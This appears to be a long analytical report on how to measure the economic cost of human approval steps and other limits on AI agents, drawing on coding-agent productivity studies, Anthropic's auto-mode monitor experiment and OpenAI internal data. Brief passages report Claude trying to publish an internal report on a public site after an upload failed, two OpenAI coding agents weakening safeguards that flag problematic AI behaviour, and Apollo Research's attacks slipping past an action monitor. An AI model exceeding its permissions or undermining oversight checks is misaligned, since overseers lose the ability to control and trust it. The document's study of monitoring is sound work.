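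Readers of business news can easily mistake repeated reports of one forecast about agents for independent evidence. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reported the forecast that month. Teo's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) and Blake's *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend* (2026) repeated it the next year. Blake also reports Gartner's estimate that spending on agentic AI would rise 139% in 2026, so both sides of the debate can cite the same firm.

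### What the usual evidence is worth

Product launches are among the weakest evidence because companies decide for themselves what to call an agent. Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for relabelling ordinary chatbots and assistants as agents. In 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic vendors were genuine, according to Cyprus Mail. Gartner (2026) warned in May of the same practice in supply chain planning, where most products still could not produce, choose and carry out a plan without people.

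Investment figures measure real money, but they mostly show what buyers and investors expect. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner forecasts agentic AI will overtake chatbot spending by 2027* (2026) puts 2027 spending at $380.7 billion for agentic AI inside other software and $268 billion for chatbots and assistants. These totals do not distinguish agents that ask permission before every payment from agents that never ask. If limiting agents cost little, much of this money might go to agents with limits.

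Survey results differ, partly because the surveys measure different things. Gartner found that just 3% of organisations said they had hit their productivity and savings goals with AI (Moore, 2026, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*). The consultancy BCG, whose index Blake cites, found that nearly half of companies were getting meaningful value from AI, up from roughly 5% a year earlier. Another Gartner survey, of 1,303 respondents, found that 22% of organisations had spread AI successfully across several business units (Kitson, 2026, *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully*). All three findings could be accurate, but they concern AI in general, and a company can miss its savings goals with either a tool or an agent.

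Cancelled projects are ambiguous for a similar reason. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reports that more than half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. Unclear goals would be as likely to ruin a project with approval steps as one without. A deeper problem, raised by a commenter on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, is that firms do not know how they would have performed without agents.

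Stated preferences for control are slightly better evidence, but people may not act on them. A Gartner survey found that consumers want AI to help them shop but not to decide what they buy. Finance leaders told Teo they wanted an AI-assisted organisation rather than an autonomous one. The system Teo and a co-author built to meet this wish investigated and resolved invoice errors by itself, and consulted a person only when it could not. On the ladder of restraints, that is closer to automatic checks than to approval of each action. So people can sincerely ask for assistance and still accept a system that mostly acts alone.

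The table gives rough, illustrative ratios for these observations and some stronger ones. Each side should replace the ratios with its own before looking at any results. "Viable" and "not viable" refer to whether limits on agency are economically viable without a rule.

| Observation | Favours | Rough ratio | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large company launches an agent | Not viable | 1.0–1.1 | It has relabelled an older product |
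| Spending on agents overtakes spending on chat assistants | Not viable | 1.1–1.3 | Many of the agents have approval steps |
| Most firms in a survey report using agents | Not viable | 1.1–1.3 | Respondents count pilots and assistants |
| Firms cancel many agent projects | Viable | 1.0–1.3 | Unclear goals or poor data, which would also ruin a tool |
| Agents beat answer-only systems on a benchmark | Not viable | 1.1–1.5 | The agents ran on a newer model, and mistakes cost nothing |
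| Customers say they want the final decision | Viable | 1.2–2 | They will buy whatever is convenient |
| Hospitals keep a doctor's signature that the law requires | A rule can last | 1.5–3 | Doctors sign without reading |
| With no rule, users drop approval as fast where errors are costly as where they are trivial | Not viable | 5–10 | Users have not yet suffered a costly error |
| In a matched trial over two model generations, approval costs under a tenth in several fields | Viable | 10–20 | The tasks were too short for delays to matter |
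| In the same trial, even the best-arranged approval costs half the output in every field | Not viable | 10–20 | Clumsy review software or untrained reviewers |
| For years, buyers choose the restrained version at an equal price with no legal compulsion | Viable | 10 or more | The agents on sale are still unreliable |
| A predictor trained without outcome rewards matches the best agents at equal compute | Goal-free training is affordable | 10–20 | The test rewarded forecasting and little else |
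| Such a predictor falls far behind | Goal-free training is costly | 1.4 for one attempt, perhaps 10 for many | The training method is new |

The trial in the table runs over two generations of models because testing only one wouldn't show whether a low cost was about to rise. The formula for slow human approval predicts such a rise.

Repeating a trial also guards against bad luck. Good describes a result of Turing's for evidence whose weight follows a normal distribution. If an experiment should yield 16 decibans in favour of the truth on average, a factor of 40, there is still a one-in-six chance that it will yield a factor below 2.5, and a 1 in 740 chance that it will favour the wrong hypothesis by more than 100 to 1. By the same formula, a trial that should yield an average factor of 10 will favour the wrong hypothesis about once in seven times. Two such trials together will do so about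 once in 15, provided the second uses new tasks and new reviewers.

### Four confounds and their remedies

A confound is something other than the cost of restraint that could produce the same observation. It can be present even if the explanation being tested is correct. For example, a bank might keep its approval steps partly because agents make mistakes and partly because its customers like to deal with people. *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier's 2011 Process Tracing Article* (2019) makes this point about rival explanations in general, in the context of process tracing, a method for explaining single cases. Because showing that a confound exists is not enough, the remedies below try to measure or remove each one.

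Immature agents make limits on agency look more economically viable than they are. If an agent fails half its jobs, people will prefer a tool, but they may change their minds when the agent improves. This was a serious problem for evidence from 2025, when Gartner described most agentic projects as early experiments driven mostly by hype. A study can avoid this problem by counting only jobs on which the agent, working alone, already meets a fixed standard, such as making no more errors than an experienced employee. If people still choose to approve the agent's actions on those jobs, immaturity is no longer a good explanation.

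Subsidised prices can distort the comparison in the other direction. AI companies may sell computation below cost to win customers, and an agent that explores many dead ends uses more computation than a tool whose user stops it early. One commenter under Marcus's post asked where the savings would come from once companies paid the full price. Experimenters can answer this by recording the computation each version uses and recalculating the result at several prices. Suppose that repairing the online shop's payment fault takes $2 of computation with an agent, or 50 cents of computation and $20 of a reviewer's time with a restrained system. The agent remains cheaper until the price of computation rises more than 13-fold, so subsidies hardly matter. If the break-even point were a rise of 20%, the result might not hold the following year.

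Firms keep legally required approval steps whatever they cost. Observers can look at similar work that has no such requirement, and watch what happens when a requirement begins or ends. They should also ask about liability and insurance, because a firm may keep a reviewer to defend itself in court even when no statute requires one. The two sides must agree before the comparison whether liability counts as a shared rule, since otherwise each will classify it to suit the result.

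Agents often get the newest models first. When a company launches a model in its agent but leaves last year's model in its chat assistant, the newer model's advantage looks like an advantage of agency. Experimenters should give the agent and the restrained version the same model, information and total budget for computation and people. The comparison will still favor the agent if the developers trained the model to work alone, because the restrained version then has to use a model designed for something else. The teams behind the two versions should therefore get equal time and money to adapt them before the trial begins.

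Teo's results show why the whole system matters as well as the model. Teo and a co-author ran four configurations on the same 44 test invoices. The most expensive resolved 91% without human help, a budget version 95%, and a mid-priced one all of them. Only four invoices separated the best from the worst, so the ranking is weak evidence. The difference was larger when they kept the premium reasoning agent but gave it a cheaper program for reading documents: the agent used roughly 68% more computation per invoice because it had to clean up the text first. A trial of limits on agency could mislead in the same way if one version received better documents or software.

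Reviewers who approve proposals without reading them would also spoil a trial, because they cost very little and would make restraint look cheaper than it is. Blake (2026) reports in *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall* that the consultancy Thoughtworks warned of such "human in the loop theater" in November 2026. Experimenters can detect it by planting bad proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject.

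### Tests that can decide only one way

The matched trial would be strong evidence that restraint is viable if it found small costs in every field, but only weak evidence against it otherwise. The chance of that result was 0.6 if restraint was viable and 0.05 if it was not. The chances of any other result are therefore 0.4 and 0.95, a ratio of 0.42. Any other result would be ambiguous by the definition above, since it would lower the probability that restraint is viable only from 50% to 30%. Viable restraint could fail the trial because one field was badly chosen or the reviewers were new to the work.

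By the same arithmetic, a test with two outcomes is decisive whichever way it turns out only if one outcome is at least 90% probable on one hypothesis and at most 10% probable on the other. Few tests of a market meet that standard. A trial can do better by recording how much output is lost instead of a pass or a fail, because losing half the output in every field is much stronger evidence against the viability of limits than losing 12%.

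Training a predictor without outcome rewards is an even more lopsided test. Suppose the first serious team has a 30% chance of matching the best agents if such training can compete, and a 2% chance of appearing to match them if it can't. Success would then have a likelihood ratio of 15, which would be decisive. Failure would have a ratio of 0.7/0.98, or about 1/1.4, because most first attempts fail anyway. Reaching 1/10 would take seven independent failures, and failures by teams that copied each other's methods would not be independent. A predictor that fell further behind with every increase in compute would be more informative than one that only lost, because new methods usually improve with practice.

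The form of a hypothesis also affects whether a test can prove or refute it. A single field where restraint is expensive would refute the claim that restraint is cheap everywhere, as high-speed trading already has for the strictest version, but no number of successes would prove it. One well-documented field would establish the claim that restraint is cheap in some fields, but a hundred failures would not refute it, because restraint could still be cheap in another field. Political scientists use "hoop test" for a test that a hypothesis must pass to remain viable, and "smoking-gun test" for one that strongly confirms the hypothesis if passed. Defenders of restraint tend to propose smoking-gun tests, while critics tend to propose hoop tests. Both can be useful, as long as nobody treats passing a hoop test as proof or failing a smoking-gun test as refutation.

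### Duhem's objection

Even after a good trial, the losing side could dispute what the result shows. If approval cost 40%, its defenders could blame the review software, and if it cost 3%, critics could say that the agents were immature. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argues in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that experiments in physics generally have this problem, because a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone. The prediction depends on the hypothesis together with other theories and assumptions about the instruments, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is wrong.

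Duhem's main example is an experiment on the speed of light. Newton's followers held that light consisted of particles, and their theory implied that it travelled faster in water than in air. The rival wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault found that light was slower in water, and François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, thought such a result would prove that light was a wave. Duhem argued that it counted against Newton's system as a whole, including assumptions about how water and air act on the particles. He thought physicists could have changed those assumptions and built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to.

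Pierre Duhem thought crucial experiments were impossible partly because refuting one of two theories proves the other only if there is no third. Physicists had debated whether light was a stream of particles or a mechanical wave, for example, and James Clerk Maxwell later showed that it could be an electrical disturbance. The dispute about limits on AI agency could also have an answer that neither side has proposed. Professional associations might, for instance, keep expensive approval steps that no law requires for decades to protect their members' jobs.

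Duhem also discusses a way of protecting a claim by definition. If a body in free fall does not accelerate uniformly, a physicist can always say that it was not falling freely. Someone who believes that agents win in any competitive market could likewise say that any market where they lose is not competitive. No evidence could then refute the belief, and it would no longer predict anything about actual markets.

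The usual reply is that the two sides can agree on their other assumptions in advance. This helps because the same result can be decisive for one person and much weaker evidence for another who trusts the trial less. Suppose a critic of restraint thinks that a sound trial would never find small costs in several fields, but that a flawed one would find them half the time. If the critic puts the chance of a flaw at one in ten, the probability of the result is 0.05, as in the original example. If the critic puts it at four in ten, the probability is 0.2. With the other figure still at 0.6, the ratio falls from 12 to 3.

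Experimenters can also use the critic's doubts to improve the experiment. If the critic suspects that the tasks are too short, the experimenters can draw them at random from a company's real backlog. If the critic worries that the agents are immature, both sides can set a reliability standard and drop any task on which the agent fails to meet it. If the critic objects that a cost of 8% would ruin a firm with a 5% profit margin, the threshold has to be lower in that industry. Each correction the critic accepts makes a flaw less likely, so the result is stronger evidence whichever side it favours.

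Experimenters can check many of these assumptions separately, which Duhem thought physicists could not do. He compared a physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart to find the fault, and not to a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel. A trial of restraint is in some respects more like the watch, because experimenters can test the reviewers with planted errors and the agent on jobs with known answers before combining them. Duhem also thought testing was logically much simpler in physiology, where an experimenter cuts a nerve and observes whether the limb still moves. Removing an approval step and timing the job is more like that experiment than like Foucault's.

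Nobody can list every assumption beforehand, so some disputes will survive the result. But anyone who explains away a result takes on new commitments. Duhem describes how Henri Poincaré saved a hypothesis about polarised light from an experiment that seemed to refute it, but had to change how physicists measured the light's intensity. Similarly, a critic who blames immature agents after losing a trial must expect the limits to cost more with the next generation of models, which the experimenters can check. *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (Joy, 1979) argues that Duhem never held that people could save any hypothesis indefinitely by adjusting others.

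Duhem thought that good sense ends such disputes. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory for years by repeatedly correcting it, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment although logic did not force him to. Duhem thought vanity delayed this kind of judgment more than anything else, because it makes people lenient toward their own theory and harsh toward its rival. Companies that sell agents and organisations that raise money for tools have financial interests as well, so they are more likely to agree on fair assumptions before either knows the result.

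## Measuring the cost of restraint in software work

Agents have spread further in programming than in most other work, and programmers leave unusually good records. GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, records the date and author of every change, so researchers can compare people's output before and after they adopt a new tool. But most studies so far compare whole products, which differ in many ways besides how freely they act.

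A matched trial would keep the model, information and budget the same and vary only how freely the model may act. At an online shop, for example, experimenters could randomly decide for each software repair whether the model may only answer questions, must ask before every action, must ask once about its plan, or may work freely under automatic checks. Three months later, they would count the repairs that still worked and the faults that got through.

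Studies usually report how much output programmers gain by using an agent, but the cost of restraint is the share of potential output they lose without one. If dropping a restraint raises output by a fraction x, keeping it loses x/(1 + x) of what the programmers could have produced. A 25% gain therefore corresponds to a 20% cost. The cost is below 10%, the threshold for "cheap", if the gain is under about 11%.

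### Random trials and their volunteers

The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) has come closest to this design, although it compared AI with no AI and so did not directly test restraint. Experienced programmers listed real tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). In a second trial, which began that August, ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

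METR considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants worked on something else while their agents ran, so nobody could say exactly how long a task had taken.

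Volunteers in a trial of restraint would give up less, since all of them would keep their AI. Even so, people who have stopped approving their agent's commands may refuse to start again. Experimenters could limit the problem by drawing tasks from an employer's list, so that participants cannot choose which to submit. They should also measure a week's output instead of the minutes each task takes, because an agent that doesn't need supervision lets its user do two jobs at once, and this is part of what users lose under restraint.

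METR's results also indicate that a trial of restraint would need several thousand tasks. METR's second trial covered just over 800, and its estimate for new recruits has a margin of 12 percentage points either way. Narrowing that margin to 5 points, enough to distinguish a 3% slowdown from a 15% one, takes (12/5)², or nearly six times as much data.

### A copilot and an agent in the same hands

A much smaller experiment, reported in *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), did compare a tool with an agent. In the spring of 2025, the researchers recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions. Each student spent 40 minutes on one task with Copilot and 40 minutes on a similar task with OpenHands, an agent that writes files, runs commands and corrects its own mistakes. The students got 5 of 20 tasks right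 with Copilot (25%) and 12 of 20 with the agent (60%).

At face value, restricting students to Copilot reduced their correct work by 58%. Students who succeeded with the agent spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time, about half the 25.1 minutes spent by those who succeeded with Copilot. Including the time the agent spent working, they took 27.9 minutes, so they did not finish any sooner.

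This study falls well short of the ideal trial. The sample was small, and the students had never used an agent. They could choose among several models in Copilot, but the agent always ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Chen and colleagues judged those models similar in ability but did not hold the model constant.

The choice of tasks matters more. Chen and colleagues looked for problems that existing agents could not solve alone, so the agent's twelve successes were mostly joint work. A person was in charge in both halves of the experiment, which differed in who did the typing, setup and testing. With Copilot, students spent much of their time installing software before they could run anything, which took one of them about eight minutes. An agent that had to ask permission would have done the same installation after a few clicks from the student. The result is therefore evidence that limiting an AI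 to giving answers is expensive, but it is weak evidence about approval steps.

Many of the students still preferred Copilot for future work, and 55% said they understood its output better. One student asked the agent why it had created ten files with more than 1,000 lines each. If understanding the code saves trouble later, a count of correct tasks after 40 minutes doesn't measure all of the tool's value.

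### When the default becomes an agent

Companies that already use an AI editor offer a more realistic comparison. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, on the website of Cursor, which makes such an editor, summarises a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. After Cursor made its agent the default, companies that were already customers merged 39% more pull requests, relative to the trend among companies that did not use Cursor. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging it adds them to the project. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not change significantly.

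A gain of 39% implies that the older mode yields 28% less than the new one. Sarkar's design has a clear advantage because the new default reached all of these customers, including those who would not have sought out an agent. Its weakness is the comparison group, which consists of companies outside Cursor. If models improved during the study, Cursor's customers would have gained from better suggestions even without an agent, while the comparison companies might have gained less, and the 28% would include some of that improvement.

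Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, dealt with this by comparing projects with similar ones. They studied open-source projects on GitHub after the first pull request from an agent. In projects with no earlier sign of AI tools, commits, the saved sets of related changes that make up the basic record of programming work, rose by 36%. In projects that already used AI editors, commits rose by 3% compared with similar projects that also used them. The 3% rise was not statistically significant, and the standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of 14% to a rise of 23%.

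The 3% figure is more relevant because the dispute is about moving from a tool to an agent, but it is probably too low. The editors in the study, including Cursor and Copilot, may already have had agent modes, in which case the study partly compared agents with agents. Sarkar's estimate is probably too high, so the loss from doing without an agent in these settings plausibly lies between 3% and 28%, a range that includes the 10% threshold.

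Agarwal and colleagues also found that after projects adopted agents, code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 35% in those new to AI and 43% in those that already used it. Sarkar's steady reversal rate doesn't contradict this, because programmers reverse changes that fail quickly, whereas complicated code causes trouble months later. Complexity had begun rising in some projects before they adopted agents, so agents may not have caused all of the increase. An estimate of what restraint costs should subtract any value lost to the complexity agents add from the gains they bring.

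### From commits to releases

The largest study follows work further, from the first line of code to the published product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, together with private Microsoft data on who used which AI tools. They studied three generations of tools:

- autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types;
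- supervised agents, which edit files and run code while the programmer watches and approves changes;
- autonomous agents, which take a task away and return a finished pull request.

Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a similarly active programmer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI unnoticed. They compared the two over the following months. The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share of output a programmer would forgo by staying with autocomplete.

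| Output | Autocomplete only | All three generations | Forgone by staying with autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 17.3 | 81% |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 | 62% |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 | 50% |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 | 56% |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 | 15% |

Critics of restraint can cite a loss of half the commits, while defenders can cite a loss of about 15% of the releases from the same data. Releases are closer to what customers pay for, but they are rarer, and the estimate covers only programmers who had published one shortly before adopting, which excludes most of the sample. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but by about 1% or less among users of the supervised agents from GitHub and OpenAI. Depending on the product, staying with autocomplete would have reduced releases by between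 almost nothing and 21%.

The loss might be even smaller if measured by use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and a growing share of the apps found almost no audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which, and their data exclude software that companies write for themselves.

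Limiting AI to autocomplete is much stricter than most safety proposals require. Comparing supervised agents with autonomous ones better reflects the effect of requiring human approval. Without autonomous agents, programmers would have made about 12% fewer commits and 29% fewer pull requests. The study has no matching figure for releases, because autonomous agents cannot publish them. A person must also review and merge the agents' pull requests. Every arrangement in the study therefore kept a human decision near the end, so the results cannot show the value of removing it.

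### Better models or more freedom?

The autocomplete figures come from 2022 and the agent figures from 2025. The models behind all these tools improved greatly in between, so part of the gain comes from that improvement.

Demirer and colleagues provide direct evidence that the model matters. They followed programmers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The boost to their commits leveled off under two successive models, then rose sharply when Anthropic introduced a third, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The people and the product were the same, and the researchers attribute the rise mainly to the model. Users of the 2022 autocomplete tool, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise.

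The users also differed. Before adopting the tools, autocomplete users averaged about 18 commits a week and agent users about 6, and all the tools helped less active programmers most. Among the most active quarter of each group, who had similar commit records, autocomplete raised commits by 21%, supervised agents by a further 62 percentage points and autonomous agents by 7 more. For them, staying with autocomplete would have meant giving up 36% of commits instead of half. Some of the gain may also reflect busy periods, when people are more likely to try new tools. Adopters of Docker, which packages software and involves no AI, made 23% more commits in the long run.

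All of these corrections lower the estimated cost of restraint. Correcting for the study's age would raise it, because the study's agents date from 2025 and agents have become far more capable since. So the 15% may overstate what agency itself was worth in 2025 but understate what it is worth now.

### Why so little of the gain reaches the customer

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by treating software as a chain of stages. At each stage, people combine the previous stage's output with their own work, such as checking that output, fitting it together and deciding whether it is worth having. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above one, more of either input can largely replace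 the other. The value that best fits the autocomplete data is 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

Suppose that a stage gives equal weight to the AI's output, A, and human work, H, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula for the stage's total output is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the AI's output doubles while people do no more than before, the total rises by 21%. If the AI's output grows without limit, the term with A vanishes and the total rises by only 26%, to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times its original level.

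Demirer and colleagues' best fit gives the incoming work a weight of three quarters, which raises the maximum gain from a single stage to 59%. But code passes through five further stages before release, and the gain shrinks at each one. When the fitted formula is applied five times, even unlimited code would increase releases by only about 9%. The agents in the study increased releases by more than that because they also helped with the later stages.

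These results suggest that approval steps reduce output only slightly at present, because so much else is slow. But the same formula shows why people will want to remove them. The table gives the total output of the equal-weight stage and how it changes when the supply of human work doubles.

| AI output | Total with human work at 1 | Total with human work at 2 | Gain from doubling human work |
|---|---|---|---|
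| 1 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 21% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 65% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 2.51 | almost 100% |

When code is plentiful, human attention is almost the only limit on output, so freeing some of it is very valuable. If approvals take a fifth of programmers' time and contribute nothing to the product, dropping them leaves 25% more time for other work. Before AI adds anything, that extra time would raise output by about 10%, which means the approvals reduce output by about 9%, a small loss. With unlimited AI output, the extra time would raise total output by the full 25%, which means the same approvals reduce it by 20%.

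The speed formula for slow human approval also predicted a rising cost, but with no ceiling, because it treats approval as the only slow step. Here the cost cannot exceed the share of human time spent on approvals, as long as people still have other work to do. If agents also took over testing and design, that ceiling would rise, because approvals would make up a larger share of the remaining human work.

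The elasticity is a rough estimate. Demirer and colleagues fitted two numbers to the gains at five stages, assumed they were the same at every stage, and held human effort fixed, although in practice people move their time to wherever it is scarce. They call the model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive. The model's human input also covers far more than approval. Deciding which features a shop needs, for example, is work that no safety rule requires and that would remain if every approval step disappeared.

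### Approving commands and approving plans

Whether an approval step is worth its cost depends on what it catches. Anthropic tested this for Claude Code, which used to ask its user's permission for commands by default. As an alternative, Anthropic built an automatic check on each action that lets safe ones through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

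The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the automatic check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They refused only six commands that the check let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

For the online shop, approvals pay for themselves only if they prevent at least one $50,000 mistake in every 2,500 jobs. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands reaches that level if one job in 340 contains such a command. With the automatic check already running, the reviewer catches so few additional dangerous commands that one job in 14 would have to contain one, and few shops would keep a coding agent that dangerous.

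Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no data of their own to lose, and might have been more careful at their own companies. The check also did worse in an outside test. The safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks designed to fool it, and it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. A full comparison would also count false alarms, since a check that blocked everything would catch every danger, but Anthropic says only that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

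Even with those reservations, 13.6% is so low that approving each command looks like a poor safeguard as most people use it. It also seems to reduce output. Business customers who adopted the automatic check submitted about 25% more pull requests, which implies that approving commands by hand reduced pull requests by 20%. But these customers chose to adopt the check, and teams with more work to hand over probably had more reason to do so. Pull requests also overstate finished work. With Demirer and colleagues' supervised agents, releases rose less than a third as much as pull requests. If the same proportion held here, approving commands by hand would reduce releases by about 7%.

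The check also limits what the agent may do, so the comparison is between two kinds of restraint. On this evidence, moving two rungs down the ladder saved time and let fewer dangerous commands through. That supports Branwen's point that a human reviewer can make results worse, but it also supports defenders of restraint who are willing to replace human approval with something faster.

People seem to take plans more seriously than individual commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of the commands. Anthropic thinks the gap arises because people approve commands by reflex, and its experiment supports that interpretation. But the rejection rates alone don't show that reviewing plans is 13 times as useful, because most commands are routine and should be approved, while people can reject a plan simply because they would have designed something else.

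A job also contains many commands and usually one plan. At those rates, reviewing the 40 commands in the shop's repair would take 20 minutes and produce 1.2 refusals on average, or one every 17 minutes. Reviewing the plan would take five minutes and produce 0.39 refusals on average, or one every 13 minutes. The two kinds of review produce refusals at similar rates, but people can refuse a plan before any work is wasted, and they can judge it from what they know about the business.

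Plans also don't cover everything an AI does. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. No reviewer could have spotted this in the plan, because Claude improvised it after the upload failed, but the automatic check blocked it. This suggests having people approve the plan and software monitor the individual actions, which would take the shop about five minutes a job. Drexler recommended roughly this division of labour, with people deciding strategy and machines handling the rest.

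Anthropic's testers saw a dangerous command but not a plan with an equally dangerous step, so that experiment is still needed. If reviewers caught most such plans, plan approval would be useful and take little effort. If they caught 14%, the 39% rejection rate would mostly reflect matters of taste.

### How much agents finish alone

An approval step can slow an agent only on work it could have finished without help. OpenAI tracks how often this happens among its own researchers, who use coding agents all day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the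 agents, so better agents may not account for the whole increase.

The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. A person has to step in on most of those coding tasks anyway, so a scheduled approval may take little more staff time than the help the agent already needed. In monitoring, most approvals would interrupt an agent that was going to succeed. The same rule could therefore cost a company much more in one team than in another.

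An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. This supports Drexler's view that some human involvement is part of the job rather than a cost of restraint. An agent can also finish a task alone without doing it safely. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

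OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. These figures compare having agents with having none, so they set an upper limit on what these researchers think they could lose if agents were restrained. Supervised agents would presumably keep much of that value, but OpenAI did not ask about them.

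A restriction at OpenAI shows how the choice of measure can hide economic losses. In August 2026, the company required researchers to run Astra, a powerful new model, only in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by a further 59%, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction therefore looks severe when measured by the computing power devoted to Astra's class and minor when measured by total computing power. Neither measure shows how much less the substitute work was worth.

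This was a security measure and involved no approval steps, but programmers could respond to approval steps in the same way. If the shop required approval for one agent and its staff quietly moved their repairs to another, output would hold up and the restraint would appear not to affect it. Experimenters would have to record the work that participants do outside the trial's tools, or they would mistake evasion for evidence that the restraint doesn't reduce output.

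## Comparing fields where a human must decide with fields where none need to

Programmers have had capable agents for only a few years, too short a time to show whether approval steps will last. Chess players, traders, pilots, radiologists and drivers have worked alongside automation for much longer. Their fields differ in who takes the final action, whether law, liability or performance keeps a person involved, and what happened to that person as the machines improved.

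### Chess and high-speed trading

In advanced chess, where a human and a program play as a team, the human at first chose the moves. Around the early 2000s, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, players who were not even grandmasters let the program do most of the work and added strength by choosing among the moves it suggested. Eventually the humans were losing games through mistakes, and people moved to preparing openings before play began, when they had time to think. No law required a human to choose the moves, and a bad move could lose only a game, so performance determined the human's role.

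In ordinary chess, programs have been stronger than any grandmaster for about two decades, yet tournaments ban them and audiences still follow human players. These customers pay to see humans make the decisions. Some patients or defendants may also want a human doctor or judge to decide, and a study that measured only accuracy would not detect this preference.

High-speed trading firms cannot wait for a person to approve each order, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission does not require them to. Its 2010 market access rule requires brokers to have controls to block orders that exceed preset limits or look like errors. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012, and the commission fined it for inadequate controls. Even after a loss of that size, the regulator enforced automatic checks, which are two rungs below approval of each action on the ladder of restraints.

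### When a reviewer adds accuracy

Chess suggests that a human partner helps until the machine becomes much better than the person, and then makes the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this idea across many tasks by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these systems were tools in the strict sense.

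The differences here are given as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

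Two tasks from one of those experiments show why. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. If people and AI make their mistakes independently, they disagree about roughly 48% of the hotel reviews. The combined accuracy of 69% then means that people chose the right answer in about 60% of those disagreements, while always trusting the AI would have been right in 69%. On the same assumption, when only one of the two had identified the bird correctly, people chose the right answer about 86% of the time.

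The same arithmetic gives a general condition. Let h be the person's accuracy and m the AI's, with the AI at least as accurate. The person improves on the AI only by choosing correctly, when exactly one of them is right, more often than

m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

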